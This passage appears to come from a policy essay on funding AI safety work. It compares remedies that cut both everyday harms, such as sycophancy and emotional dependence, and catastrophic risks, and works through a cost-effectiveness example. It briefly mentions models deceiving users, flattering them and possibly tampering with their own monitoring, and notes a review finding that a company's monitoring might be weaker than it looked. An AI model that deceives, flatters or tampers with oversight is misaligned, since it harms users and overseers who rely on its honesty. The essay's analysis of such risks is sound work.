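Some measures reduce both kinds of risk, so a funder doesn't always have to choose between them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single change to a general-purpose model can reduce many risks. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked on deception as well as sycophancy. Methods that make a model more honest could help both a user who wants reassurance and an engineer who asks whether the model has tampered with its monitoring. Companies that release a new model to a few users first, and can withdraw it quickly, limit the damage from both flattery and more dangerous behaviour.

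Liability could also help reduce both everyday harms and catastrophic risks, but no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe, which is one reason to require insurance.

Other measures help with only one kind of risk. Protecting a model from theft doesn't help a lonely user, and reminding people to take breaks doesn't prevent cyberattacks. Some remedies also conflict with protecting privacy, because a company that scans conversations for signs of distress or bomb-making has to read more of what people write in private.

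A remedy that addresses both problems can be the best use of money even if it is not the best remedy for either. In the worked example, when specialist work on dependence and specialist work on catastrophe are tied, each saves 4,000 years of life per million dollars. For the same money, a programme 60 per cent as effective against each problem would save 2,400 years on each, or 4,800 in total.

Outside review is promising. Anthropic let METR see examples that the public couldn't, and METR learned from them that the company's monitoring might be weaker than it looked. Reviewers with similar access to OpenAI's records could check how the company detects emotional attachment, how often its detection is wrong, and whether the share of attached users falls after an update. OpenAI already has the data, so a review would mainly require reviewers' time and work to protect users' privacy.
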